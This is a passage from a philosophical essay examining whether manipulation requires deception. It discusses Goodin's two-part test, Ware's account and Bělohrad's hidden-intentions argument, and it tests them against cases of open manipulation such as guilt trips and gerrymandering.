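# Does Manipulation Require Deception?

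## The question and the concepts it needs

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from both argument and force. Nagging, flattery, emotional blackmail and confidence tricks are all called manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on what they have in common. One long-running dispute is whether manipulating someone requires deceiving them.

Two cases from Cohen's (2023) *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* show why the answer is not obvious. In the first, a man who woke up in a foul mood is waiting to cross the road when a passerby asks whether the street leads to the market. He knows the answer, but a truthful reply might bring a second question, so he says "No clue!" and the passerby walks on. In the second, a mother dislikes a trivial decision that concerns only her daughter's life, and asks how her daughter can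 do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees perfectly well what her mother is doing, but it works on her anyway.

Cohen thinks that the mother manipulates even though she deceives nobody, and that the man's plain lie is deception but not manipulation. Other philosophers reject one or the other of these judgments.

### Between argument and force

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons and arguments. Coercion means influencing someone by force, or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in their 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A doctor wants a patient to take a drug that the patient needs. The doctor could convince or coerce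 the patient, but could also make it clear that a refusal would upset the doctor. The patient, intimidated and still unconvinced, might then take the drug to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation.

In the encyclopedia entry's running example, Irving has failed to argue Tonya into doing what he wants and is unwilling to force her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation, though people may disagree about particular ones. Exaggeration obviously relies on false beliefs, but nagging does not seem to.

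It would be convenient to define manipulation as whatever influence is left over once argument and coercion are taken out, but the leftovers include too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no rational evidence of what they are like from day to day, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The leftover definition also has a drastic consequence if one adds that manipulation is always wrong, since argument would then be the only legitimate way to influence anybody. (Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for something else again, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brain surgery or indoctrination. The dispute about deception concerns the everyday kind.)

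### Lying, deceiving and leaving someone ignorant

Deception covers more than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions of both and many alternatives. Under the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A child who tells a parent there is no homework today, knowing that there is some, has lied even if the parent does not believe it.

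On the traditional analysis, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving does not require making a statement. A householder who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief who falls for it. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so a manipulator whose lie fails has only attempted to deceive.

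Misleading with truths means saying only true things in order to produce a false belief. Suppose John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but if John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

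Keeping someone in the dark means preventing them from learning a truth without giving them a false belief. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you do not find out about a distant earthquake, you are ignorant of the earthquake but not mistaken about it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as a kind of deception in a much-cited 1977 paper, but James Edwin Mahon has argued that it is not. Thomas Carson holds that withholding information can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it.

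Some authors define deception more narrowly than the traditional analysis does. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, introduced a category of manipulation that causes false beliefs without deceiving. In one of his examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows people associate blue with calm. Buyers then falsely believe that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Under the traditional definition, this is deception if the company intended that belief and knew it was false. Cohen disagrees, because a colour expresses no proposition and so cannot be untrue.

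The choice of definition affects the larger question, since a narrower definition of deception makes it easier to find manipulation without deception. A counterexample that depends on the narrow definition will not persuade anyone who holds the traditional one. The mother's guilt trip is a better test because it does not depend on that choice, since on Cohen's description the daughter acquires no false belief of any kind.

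### How the two concepts could relate

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to belong to a category, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough on its own to put it there. Being a parent is necessary but not sufficient for being a mother, since fathers are parents too. For the same reason, being a mother is sufficient but not necessary for being a parent. This distinction gives five possible relations between deception and manipulation, each with different consequences for the two opening cases.

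| Relation between the concepts | Deception as a condition of manipulation | The man's lie | The mother's guilt trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manipulation is deception, but not the reverse | Necessary, not sufficient | Left open | Not manipulation, unless it hides a deception |
| All deception is manipulation, but not the reverse | Sufficient, not necessary | Manipulation | Can be manipulation |
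| Both: the concepts cover exactly the same cases | Necessary and sufficient | Manipulation | Not manipulation, unless it hides a deception |
| Partial overlap | Neither | Left open | Can be manipulation |
| No overlap | Excludes manipulation | Not manipulation | Can be manipulation |

Nobody seems to deny that manipulation and deception overlap. Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions about his wife until Othello kills her, is a standard example of a manipulator, and he is also a deceiver. Several writers have defended the view that all manipulation is deception, and Radim Bělohrad's recent defense is the longest. Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, hold instead that deception is the covert kind of manipulation and that manipulation can also be open. Cohen argues that the two overlap only partly.

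These positions answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The guilt trip is relevant to whether deception is necessary for manipulation, and the lie at the crossing is relevant to whether it is sufficient. Even if the grumpy man manipulated the passerby, and every other liar manipulates too, that would not show whether manipulation is possible without deception.

A single case of manipulation without deception would refute the claim that manipulation requires deception, so the argument tends to be about whether the proposed cases are genuine. A defender of the claim can say that the guilt trip does involve deception, perhaps about the mother's motives, or that it isn't manipulation.

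### Working on a mind and rearranging a situation

That second reply has some force against a well-known case from Joel Rudinow's 1978 article "Manipulation", which Noggle quotes in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021). A man tells the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic that he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and that unless the clinic admits him he will get drunk, start brawling and end up in the emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened and admitting him would be a misuse of it. The man replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, report that they talked him down from the tower, and suggest keeping him overnight for observation. The clinic admits him. Rudinow found it intuitively beyond question that the man had manipulated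 both the policemen and the admitting officer.

The man deceived the policemen into believing that he was a suicide risk. The officer did not believe this, having heard the whole plan in advance. The man got his way with the officer by arranging things so that the officer had no workable alternative. Noggle calls influence on a person's state of mind psychological manipulation, and influence that works by changing the person's circumstances situational manipulation. He compares the first to a trick, which gets someone to choose one option while leaving the others open, and the second to a trap, which closes options off.

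Traps are common in politics. Legislators may defeat a bill by attaching an amendment so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote against the whole package. As at the clinic, a changed situation gives people a reason to change their decision. Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, can change the result even if everyone votes exactly as before. Neither tactic has to involve deception, although politicians who use them often have reason to disguise what they are doing.

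If the admitting officer was manipulated, then manipulation does not require deceiving the person one manipulates, which would settle the dispute. But in an earlier paper, *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle hesitated to call such cases manipulation and preferred "maneuvering" or "railroading". He compared maneuvering to herding cattle, where the herder works on the animal from outside, and manipulation to riding a horse. Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires deception can use this distinction to set the clinic case aside. The distinction does not apply to the guilt trip, which works on the daughter's feelings and leaves her circumstances unchanged.

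The line between the two kinds is less clear than the clinic example suggests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya if she does not do as he wishes. This changes her situation, because she can no longer keep both her plan and her friend. Yet the threat affects her mind at least as directly as Iago affects Othello's when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. A rule that sorts cases by whether the manipulator changed something outside the target's head would count Irving's threat as situational, and would not clearly classify the handkerchief case. It seems safest not to base any general conclusion about deception on situational cases alone.

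### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Whether an act was manipulative is a separate question from whether it was wrong, though calling something manipulation is usually a complaint. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a harsher version of the Irving story. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. It is natural to say both that he manipulated her and that he was right to do so. Likewise, a guilt trip over something trivial may do little harm, but that is no reason to deny that it is manipulative.

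Allen Wood has argued that the definition of manipulation should not include wrongness, because moral argument ought to point to facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it. A definition that already contains the condemnation cannot supply those facts. Most philosophers agree with him about this, though many still want a definition that helps explain why the word "manipulation" sounds like a criticism.

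Whether manipulation requires deception matters morally because the answer affects how we explain what is wrong with manipulation. Noggle suspected that philosophers had written so little about manipulation because they assumed it always involved deception. If it does, manipulation needs no moral theory of its own, because whatever makes it wrong to deceive people also makes it wrong to manipulate them. If some manipulation deceives nobody, its wrongness needs another explanation, or perhaps it is not wrong.

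Noggle took the first of those alternatives. On his account, a manipulator tries to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person, and this is an affront to the person as a rational and moral agent. Deception is then one of several ways of failing to respect people. In the forthcoming paper *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no relevant wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He concludes that manipulation is not even *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong in a way that always counts against an act but that other considerations may outweigh. Noggle and Cohen therefore agree that manipulation can occur without deception, but disagree about whether every case has some other objectionable feature.

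The question also matters for the law. The law punishes fraud and perjury, but Noggle noted in 1996 that it had no comparable prohibitions on manipulation that wasn't direct deception. He thought this was partly because it is difficult to find out what a manipulator intends. If all manipulation were deceptive, a sufficiently broad rule against deceiving people would in principle cover all of it. Otherwise, the rule would miss some manipulation even if it were perfectly enforced.

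Some philosophers doubt that any one condition covers everything people call manipulation, and Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is even necessary. Most of the debate has still been a search for such a condition, and three candidates matter most to the question about deception. The deception criterion holds that an influence is manipulative only if it deceives the person influenced. A rational-standards account defines manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or reasoning fall short of what they ought to be, so inducing undeserved guilt can qualify as readily as inducing a false belief. A will-based account defines it as influence that turns people from what they want, intend or would endorse. An account can also combine these conditions. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin required both deception and a departure from what he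 called the target's "putative will".

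## Goodin's two-part test

Goodin's book *Manipulatory Politics* is about how politicians and officials get their way. He defines manipulation as "power exercised (1) deceptively and (2) against the putative will of its objects", where the "objects" are the people subject to the power. Later in the book he turns the definition into two questions, asking whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the putative will of those subject to it. An influence is manipulative only if the answer to both is yes. Noggle, who quotes both passages, takes a person's putative will to be the decision that person would have made without the manipulation. Other readings are possible, and some cases count as manipulation on one reading but not on another.

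### Why Goodin wanted both conditions

Political scientists often define power broadly. In Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer with a baton has power in this sense, and so does a colleague with a good argument. Both can change what people were going to do, so both would count as manipulators if manipulation were defined only by the target's will. Adding "deceptively" to the definition excludes them because they act openly. Goodin wrote that manipulation, in the strongest sense of the word, "actually happens invisibly".

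Deception alone isn't enough for manipulation either. Goodin described manipulation as "bending another's will", and some deceptions bend nobody's will. Suppose a campaign inflates the attendance figures for a rally, and a voter who was always going to support the candidate believes them. The campaign has deceived her but got nothing from her that she would otherwise have refused.

Robert Wechsler, a retired research director at a government-ethics organisation, discusses the second condition in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, an account of Goodin's book. As Wechsler reads him, Goodin thought a deception counts as manipulation only if it abuses the people deceived as well as serving the deceiver. Wechsler would drop the requirement of abuse and define manipulation simply as power exercised deceptively. He doubts that anyone can say what the public's will is on matters that officials have kept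 secret from it.

That doubt seems overstated, given Wechsler's own examples. He says that nobody outside the protected circle supports a cover-up, and that nearly everyone would oppose the hidden conflicts of interest he has in mind. If he is right, we can easily presume what the public wants in these cases without asking it. The presumption is much weaker when the public is divided or has no view.

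The condition about people's will is also suited to a study of politics, where it matters who loses. Goodin thought of manipulation as something one group does to another that does not understand the rules. On the book's second-to-last page, he advised readers who want to detect manipulation to look first at who wins regularly and then investigate why.

### A candidate who keeps quiet

Noggle's list of political tactics that people call manipulation includes a candidate's deliberately concealing support for a policy that most voters oppose. To apply Goodin's questions to this case, suppose the policy is to close a local hospital. The candidate never says anything false about the hospital, but steers every interview away from it and wins.

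This was deceptive in Goodin's sense. Wechsler quotes another of Goodin's descriptions of manipulation, "influence accomplished by distorting or withholding information", and the candidate withheld the most important fact.

Whether the concealment went against a voter's putative will depends on the voter. It went against Anna's, because she opposes the closure and would have voted for the rival had she known about it. Ben also opposes the closure, but he cares more about taxes and would have voted the same way regardless. If his putative will is the decision he would have made, the concealment did not go against it. Clara wants the hospital closed and would have voted for the candidate even more gladly had she known. The candidate deceived all three, but by Goodin's test manipulated only Anna. If the candidate had announced the closure and persuaded Anna to accept it, she would have changed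 her mind about the hospital without being manipulated.

The candidate's silence manipulates Anna but not Ben, which may seem odd because the candidate treated them identically. The result makes more sense if manipulation is a form of power, since someone can have power over one person and not another, but less sense if we want to know whether the candidate behaved manipulatively. In his 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt, so the answer depends on the candidate's intention, regardless of how many votes changed.

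### Deceiving without false statements

Much of *Manipulatory Politics* catalogues political tricks, and outright lying is only one of them. According to City Ethics, Goodin divides "the politics of lying" into four strategies: lying, secrecy, propaganda and information overload.

Goodin observes that the common belief that all politicians lie protects the ones who do. Secrecy works by withholding true and relevant information. It is safer than lying because there is no lie for anyone to discover, and it can add to an official's power because the official can leak secrets or threaten to. But other officials may need the missing information to do their jobs, and anyone who knows the secret can blackmail the people keeping it.

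Goodin calls propaganda the flip side of secrecy. The propagandist spreads favourable reports instead of suppressing embarrassing ones, and the information is "accurate, as far as it goes". People who recognise propaganda discount it, so the propagandist needs to hide its source or purpose.

Information overload can also consist entirely of truths. The manipulator buries people in information until they are, in Goodin's words, "desperate for a scheme for integrating and making sense of it", and then supplies the scheme. Barnhill quotes this phrase in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* and gives the example of a member of Congress whose speech about a spending bill is full of acronyms and programmes that most citizens have never heard of. The member then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that if the bill passes, the economy tanks. That last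 claim may be false, but even if it is true, the overload has left listeners with no practical way of judging it.

Some of Goodin's other examples concern language, such as the renaming of the American War Department as the Department of Defense. You can only defend against something, so the new name presupposes that somebody is threatening the country. If a politician had asserted that there was a threat, people could have asked who was making it. Because a name is not an assertion, people who use it can take the threat for granted without considering whether it exists.

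Rhetorical trickery works similarly. The audience thinks it is following a sound argument but does not examine the premise on which the argument depends. Goodin's example is the judge or bureaucrat who claims to be "merely following the rules", which invites everyone to assume things about the rules that the speaker does not, and could not, argue for. In a related chapter on "rigging the obvious", Goodin discusses ways of making a biased choice look natural. Wechsler gives the example of a town that lets local contractors bid ten per cent more than outsiders and still win the work. The town presents this as the obvious way to protect local jobs, but most residents work elsewhere, and the contractors are among the main campaign donors.

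The last entry, symbolic rewards, covers gestures that placate citizens who were demanding something more substantial. Wechsler thinks many government ethics programmes are examples. Politicians create them after a scandal but give them little money, power or independence, and it may take the public years to notice how little the programmes do.

Goodin uses "deceptively" to cover far more than lying, and in places more than the traditional definition of deception allows, since secrecy may keep people ignorant without giving them false beliefs. Goodin also thought that the most troublesome forms of manipulation "tend to be impersonal and self-perpetuating". People who say "Department of Defense" today need not intend to mislead anyone, yet the presupposition is still in the name, so if this is deception, it may have no present deceiver.

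This breadth helps Goodin with some proposed counterexamples. Noggle offers the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover insinuated that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear. But in his 1996 paper, he treats insinuation as a way of getting people to believe falsehoods without lying. Goodin could reasonably call the advertisement deceptive if its makers did not believe what it insinuated, but the example is a better one for Noggle if they did.

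Goodin's broad sense of "deception" also makes the claim that manipulation requires deception less informative, though easier to defend. Someone could agree that all manipulation is deceptive in his sense and still deny that it always involves a false belief.

### Gerrymandering in the open

Even this broad notion of deception leaves out some political tactics. Suppose a legislature's majority redraws the electoral map and explains at a press conference that it has packed the other party's voters into as few districts as possible to win more seats. The map goes against what those voters want, but the majority has hidden nothing, so by Goodin's test this isn't manipulation.

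The same goes for a wrecking amendment, which legislators attach to a bill to make its own supporters reject it, if the amendment's sponsors openly admit this aim.

Goodin recognised that politicians get away with such tactics more easily if they are deceptive about them. Noggle replies that if gerrymandering is manipulative in itself, it should remain so when politicians do it openly. Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022) also includes a map that concentrates the opposition's support in fewer districts among its opening cases, and says that Goodin's definition conflicts with our considered judgments. But Whitfield's own definition doesn't obviously handle open gerrymandering better, because it requires the manipulator to use methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable, and a politician who explains the plan at a press conference does neither.

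One possible defense of Goodin is that publishing a tactic does not make people understand it. The political theorist Andrew Sabl argued in 2011 that politicians who exploit voting procedures often do not need to hide what they are doing. They can release huge amounts of procedural information, followed by a slanted explanation, and leave most people too confused to see how the trick works. It may not be rational for outsiders to spend the time needed to understand it. Goodin's catalogue already included this tactic, information overload, so he could count many officially open gerrymanders as deceptive. The defense fails for the press conference, because the majority explained its plan there in a sentence.

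Goodin has to say that an open gerrymander is objectionable but not manipulative. This isn't an absurd position, since Noggle himself suggests that gerrymandering may be closer to a power grab, in which politicians exploit rules meant for administration. He also suggests that, because politicians usually disguise gerrymandering, people may extend the word "manipulation" from the disguise to the tactic itself. The objection will not seem very damaging to people who share that suspicion, but it has more force for those who are sure that an openly drawn map is manipulative in the same sense as a confidence trick.

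Tactics of this kind also raise a problem for the condition about people's will. William Riker called them "heresthetic" and described them as structuring the world so you can win. He discussed a flying club whose chairman arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease. The members' preferences had no stable overall winner, so different voting procedures could produce different results, and the chairman chose one that favoured his own preference. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because no outcome-neutral procedure was available. If Riker was right, the club had no collective will for the chairman to override, although each member still had preferences. Goodin's second question would then have to be about the members individually. Noggle accepts that there may be no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts either, but points out that this does not make every map equally legitimate.

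### Ware's alternative: not knowing how one is influenced

Alan Ware had already submitted his article *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) to a journal when Goodin lent him the typescript of his own forthcoming book. Ware praised the book but decided not to revise his article to show where they agreed. Both thought that the target of manipulation is missing something important, which for Ware is knowledge or understanding of the influence itself.

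Noggle reports Ware's four conditions for A to have manipulated B. First, A must change B's tastes, lifestyle or values, B's choice, B's reasons for it, or the weight B gives those reasons. Second, A must restrict or "structure" B's alternatives so that B becomes more likely to choose as A wishes. Withholding information is one way of structuring them. Third, B must not know or not understand how A is affecting the choice. Fourth, we would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for all the results of structuring B's alternatives.

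An action can meet these conditions without giving anyone a false belief. Suppose an election official lists an ally first on the ballot because some undecided voters tend to pick the first name. The voters can read the whole list, and everything on it is true. If those voters do not know that the order is affecting them, Ware can call this manipulation. Goodin could call it manipulation only by counting the official's unstated reason for the order as withheld information.

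Ware also does not require the influence to go against the target's will. He allows that a person might want others to influence him without his knowledge, and that we might approve of the results. He would still call this manipulation, and he thinks we always judge a process negatively when it prevents someone from acting as a self-determining agent. By Goodin's test, hidden influence that a person wants would not be manipulation.

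But Ware's account, like Goodin's, does not count the gerrymander announced at the press conference as manipulation, since the voters know exactly what the majority has done. Ware's account may also exclude secret gerrymanders, which Goodin's can include. A gerrymander need not change anybody's vote, so even a secret one could fail Ware's first condition.

Ware considers open influence within families. Parents sometimes complain that their child really knows how to manipulate them, and say that they knew what the child was trying to get them to do but couldn't do anything else. Ware denies that this is manipulation. He says the child may have morally blackmailed the parents, but parents who understood what the "cunning child" was doing cannot reduce their own responsibility by claiming that the child manipulated them.

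Barnhill disagrees about such cases, holding that people are often clearly aware of manipulation even as they give in to it. Ware's appeal to responsibility doesn't settle the matter, because he explains in the same article that we can sometimes blame one person more without blaming the other any less. The parents could therefore be fully responsible for giving in even if the child manipulated them.

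Later writers have kept Ware's central idea while changing the rest. In 2019, for instance, Daniel Susser and colleagues defined manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They did not count limiting people's options as a form of manipulation.

### Beauchamp on advertising and Scanlon on false expectations

Two other philosophers are often cited alongside Goodin as tying manipulation to deception. One is Tom Beauchamp. Noggle cites his 1984 essay "Manipulative Advertising" as an explicit statement of the view that manipulation always involves deception. If Beauchamp held that view then, it does not fit the 1986 book he wrote with Ruth Faden and Nancy King, which counts the doctor's pressure on the unconvinced patient as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that book to illustrate the idea that manipulation can be a kind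 of pressure.

The other is T. M. Scanlon, whose 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* contains a rule against manipulation called Principle M. Gorin quotes it in full in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. For example, a senator might want a colleague to vote for a tax bill that he is free to support or oppose, and would otherwise oppose. She leads him to expect that if he votes for it, she will back a bridge in his district. He wants the bridge and believes that she will not back it otherwise. In fact she does not intend to back it, and she can foresee that he will suffer a significant loss if he supports the bill and gets nothing in return. Principle M forbids this unless she has some special justification.

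Like Goodin's definition, Scanlon's principle combines deception with getting someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. The senator doesn't have to say anything false, since it is enough that she leads her colleague to expect something she does not intend. Scanlon's reason is that people want to direct their efforts toward aims they have chosen, and do not want others to co-opt their plans whenever it is convenient.

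Gorin concludes that Scanlon seems committed to the view that manipulation always involves deception, because Scanlon treats unjustified manipulation as a special case of lying. But Principle M is a rule about when an act is wrong, and it can be correct without covering every kind of manipulation. Gorin also notes that the principle combines three complaints: the senator co-opts her colleague's plans, gains at his expense, and deceives him about her intentions. Someone might do any one of these without the others. The mother who makes her daughter feel guilty does not lead her to expect anything in return, so Principle M has no bearing on whether the mother manipulates her.

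## Manipulation in the open, and the search for a hidden deception

Philosophers have collected many cases like the mother's guilt trip, in which someone seems to manipulate a person who sees what is happening and why. Defenders of the deception criterion have tried to explain these cases away in several ways.

### The open cases

Cohen borrows an example from Barnhill's 2014 chapter "What Is Manipulation?" Your partner wants to take the family camping, and you do not. While you are still discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen adds that you had both agreed to make such decisions without the children. You know exactly how your partner has cornered you.

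In Cohen's example of seduction, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants her partner, Samson, to talk about things he would rather keep private. Samson finds the tactic obvious and admits that it mostly works. Nagging is even more transparent. When a teenager nags for a new phone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parent has no doubt about what the teenager wants.

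In Moti Gorin's nastier case, "Off the Wagon", two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Gorin published the case in a 2014 chapter on interpersonal manipulation, and *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk 2022) quotes it at length. Her rival tries to make her relapse so that she will no longer be a contender. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and vividly describes whatever benefits drinking has, and he is open about why he is doing it. During a stressful time, she has a drink in a moment of weakness. She then drinks more and misses days at work, and the rival gets the promotion.

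Some of these cases test the deception criterion better than others. One could object that your partner in the camping trip case changed your situation rather than working on your mind, because they gave you a real new reason to go. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, accepts that the case can be treated as manipulation of the target's environment. The 1964 "Daisy" advertisement is a doubtful test because its makers may not have believed what they insinuated about Barry Goldwater.

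One of Cohen's 2023 cases even contains a lie. Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, but he tells John that it is a bit too difficult for him and that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for this sort of flattery and gives in anyway. The lie is a flaw in the example, and Cohen later gave a version without it. In that version, someone needs a favour from a person very sensitive to flattery and praises her at every opportunity, but only for things the flatterer sincerely admires.

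Guilt trips can be sincere as well. In another of Barnhill's cases, which Klenk quotes, a father spends a weekend telling his daughter Janice that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she takes her booked trip to New York. He thinks New York is too dangerous and that Janice ought to feel guilty about worrying her parents. She cancels. The father need not say anything false or fake any feeling. Klenk expected the objection that the father does Janice no clear harm and so does not manipulate her, so he turns to "Off the Wagon".

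"Off the Wagon" seems to be the best test of the deception criterion. The rival plainly has bad intentions, and he appeals to his colleague's desire for a drink without removing any of her options. A defender of the criterion could say that he deceives her about whether drinking is worth it by dwelling on its pleasures. But the tactic can succeed without changing her mind about that, because people often have a drink while knowing that they shouldn't.

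### Whether open pressure is coercion

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. One way he replies to apparent cases of open manipulation is to classify them as coercion. As Cohen reads him, if you see what someone is doing to you and still cannot resist, that person has forced you. Bělohrad considers Rudinow's example of a wife who openly admits that she is acting seductively to keep her husband at home. Rudinow stipulated that she is certain her husband won't be able to resist, and Bělohrad says this is why she can be so explicit.

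Klenk describes a dilemma that makes this reply tempting. When an influence is open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly. This seems to leave no room for open manipulation. Klenk believes that open manipulation exists all the same, and concludes that we need a better way to distinguish it from coercion.

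The dilemma overlooks people who do something willingly but against their own better judgement, as the recovering alcoholic may have done. (Noggle has since proposed that all manipulative pressure works this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.)

Cohen answers the coercion reply with four arguments about seduction:

- **Blame.** We do not usually blame people for what others coerce them to do. If open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen thinks this would be a laughable defence in an alimony case.
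- **Consent.** Coerced sex is rape. If open seduction were coercion, sex that resulted from it would count as rape too, which Cohen calls clearly absurd.
- **Mutual seduction.** Suppose the husband in Rudinow's case realises that he can either stay at home and get nothing or stay at home and be seduced, so he starts pretending that he needs to go out. His wife sees through this and decides that playing along is still her best option. Each would then be coercing the other in a game that both have chosen to play.
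- **Mild seduction.** Drug companies often choose very attractive sales representatives, Cohen says, and their friendly attention makes doctors more willing to prescribe the companies' drugs. The doctors know what the representatives want, but it would be silly to say that pleasant attention forces a doctor to do anything.

The arguments about blame and consent are convincing against anyone who thinks that all open seduction is coercion. They are less effective against Bělohrad's remark about Rudinow's case, because if the husband literally could not resist, it would be less strange to excuse him. The sales representatives are a bigger problem for Bělohrad, since doctors obviously can resist them. Cohen's evidence that the charm works is weak, because he infers it from companies continuing to pay for it, and they might profit from the visits in other ways. But the guilt trip example supports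 the same point without relying on that evidence, since the daughter could have refused and her mother threatened her with nothing worse than a bad conscience.

How hard an influence is to resist may be a poor guide to coercion anyway. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who enjoys toying with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the million harder to resist than the threat, yet only the gang member coerces you. The recovering alcoholic in "Off the Wagon" may likewise find a drink almost irresistible, but her addiction would explain that. Her rival made no threat, and she had the reasonable alternative of saying no.

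Cohen also argues that the coercion reply would leave little manipulation to define. People normally have more control over an influence they know about than over one they don't. Seduction and guilt also work in secret, so if they were coercive in the open, they should be even more coercive when hidden. This argument seems weaker than the others. People who do not notice an influence may have no inclination to resist it, and Cohen himself later suggested, as a rough contrast, that coercion overcomes resistance while manipulation undermines it.

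In a note, Bělohrad grants a reviewer's suggestion that one of the difficult cases may be neither coercion nor manipulation, though he doubts that such a specific kind of influence has a fitting name.

### The argument from hidden intentions

Bělohrad's main argument locates the deception in the manipulator's intentions. People can say nothing false about the world and still mislead others about what they are up to. Cohen reconstructs the argument as follows:

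1. Every manipulator hides his or her true intentions.
2. Hiding one's intentions gives the other person a false belief about one's state of mind, and this is deception.

It follows that all manipulation is deception.

Bělohrad's own wording is stronger than the first premise. He writes, in a passage Noggle quotes, that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". On this view, a manipulator pretends to have a different intention rather than merely keeping quiet about her real one.

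Bělohrad also says in his notes that he is interested in attempts at manipulation. He thinks that someone who tries to manipulate has already met all the conditions for manipulating, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. So his view can allow that the daughter sees through her mother's guilt trip. If the mother pretended to be only expressing her hurt while trying to get her way, she projected a false intention, which is all the deception his view requires.

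This makes his view harder to refute, but it no longer supports the deception criterion. A failed attempt to deceive is not deception, so he can say only that this guilt trip involved attempted deception. The pretence also can't explain why the guilt trip worked, because the daughter gave in without believing it.

A reviewer pointed out to Bělohrad that one can always make an influence count as manipulation by attributing some hidden intention to the person. He replies that what matters is the person's actual intentions, and that we need good evidence of an ulterior motive before we call someone a manipulator, just as we need evidence before we call someone a liar. A defender of his view therefore can't simply assume that Janice's father has a secret purpose when the case describes him as frightened and open about it.

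### Whether a manipulator could say it out loud

Bělohrad allows that targets sometimes see through manipulators, so a counterexample needs someone who manipulates without even trying to hide the intention. The test he suggests, in a line that Cohen quotes, is "whether the manipulator can be truly explicit about her intentions".

Cohen replies that this is the wrong question, because a mother who merely announces that she could make her daughter feel guilty has not yet done anything to make her feel guilty. The guilt comes from the mother's performance, which can affect the daughter even if she recognises it as one. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Bělohrad, because a mother could announce her intention and then carry it out.

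The announcement might well spoil the effect, but that would not show that she deceives her daughter by leaving it out. Comedians would get fewer laughs if they explained every joke in advance, and nobody thinks they deceive their audiences by not explaining.

Some manipulators pass Bělohrad's test anyway. The rival in "Off the Wagon" is open about what he wants. A child can say "I'm going to keep asking until you buy me an ice cream", and the warning may even make the nagging more effective.

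Cohen's own example of an influence that survives full disclosure is the open-label placebo. A doctor prescribes pills and tells the patient they are placebos, and Cohen cites growing evidence that they work anyway. He considers this manipulation, but that is doubtful, because the patient knows what the pills are, agrees to take them and wants the result. Someone who doubts that open manipulation exists is unlikely to accept that this doctor is a manipulator, so the nagging child is a better example, though a less surprising one.

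People may also manipulate others without fully understanding their own intentions. In discussing a different question, Cohen mentions Kate Manne's description of someone who subconsciously tries to make others feel guilty by being passive-aggressive. Cohen thinks such a person intends to influence others but would not think of this as manipulation. On Bělohrad's view, manipulators must deliberately project a false intention, but it is hard to see how people could do this without admitting their real intention to themselves.

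If the child, the rival and Manne's passive-aggressive person are manipulators, these cases refute the claim that every manipulator hides an intention. Cohen also argues that a defender cannot locate the deception somewhere else. Nobody can declare an intention to deceive someone and still go through with it, he says, so every intentional deception involves a hidden intention. If some manipulation hides no intention, it cannot be intentional deception of any kind.

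### Whether hiding an intention deceives

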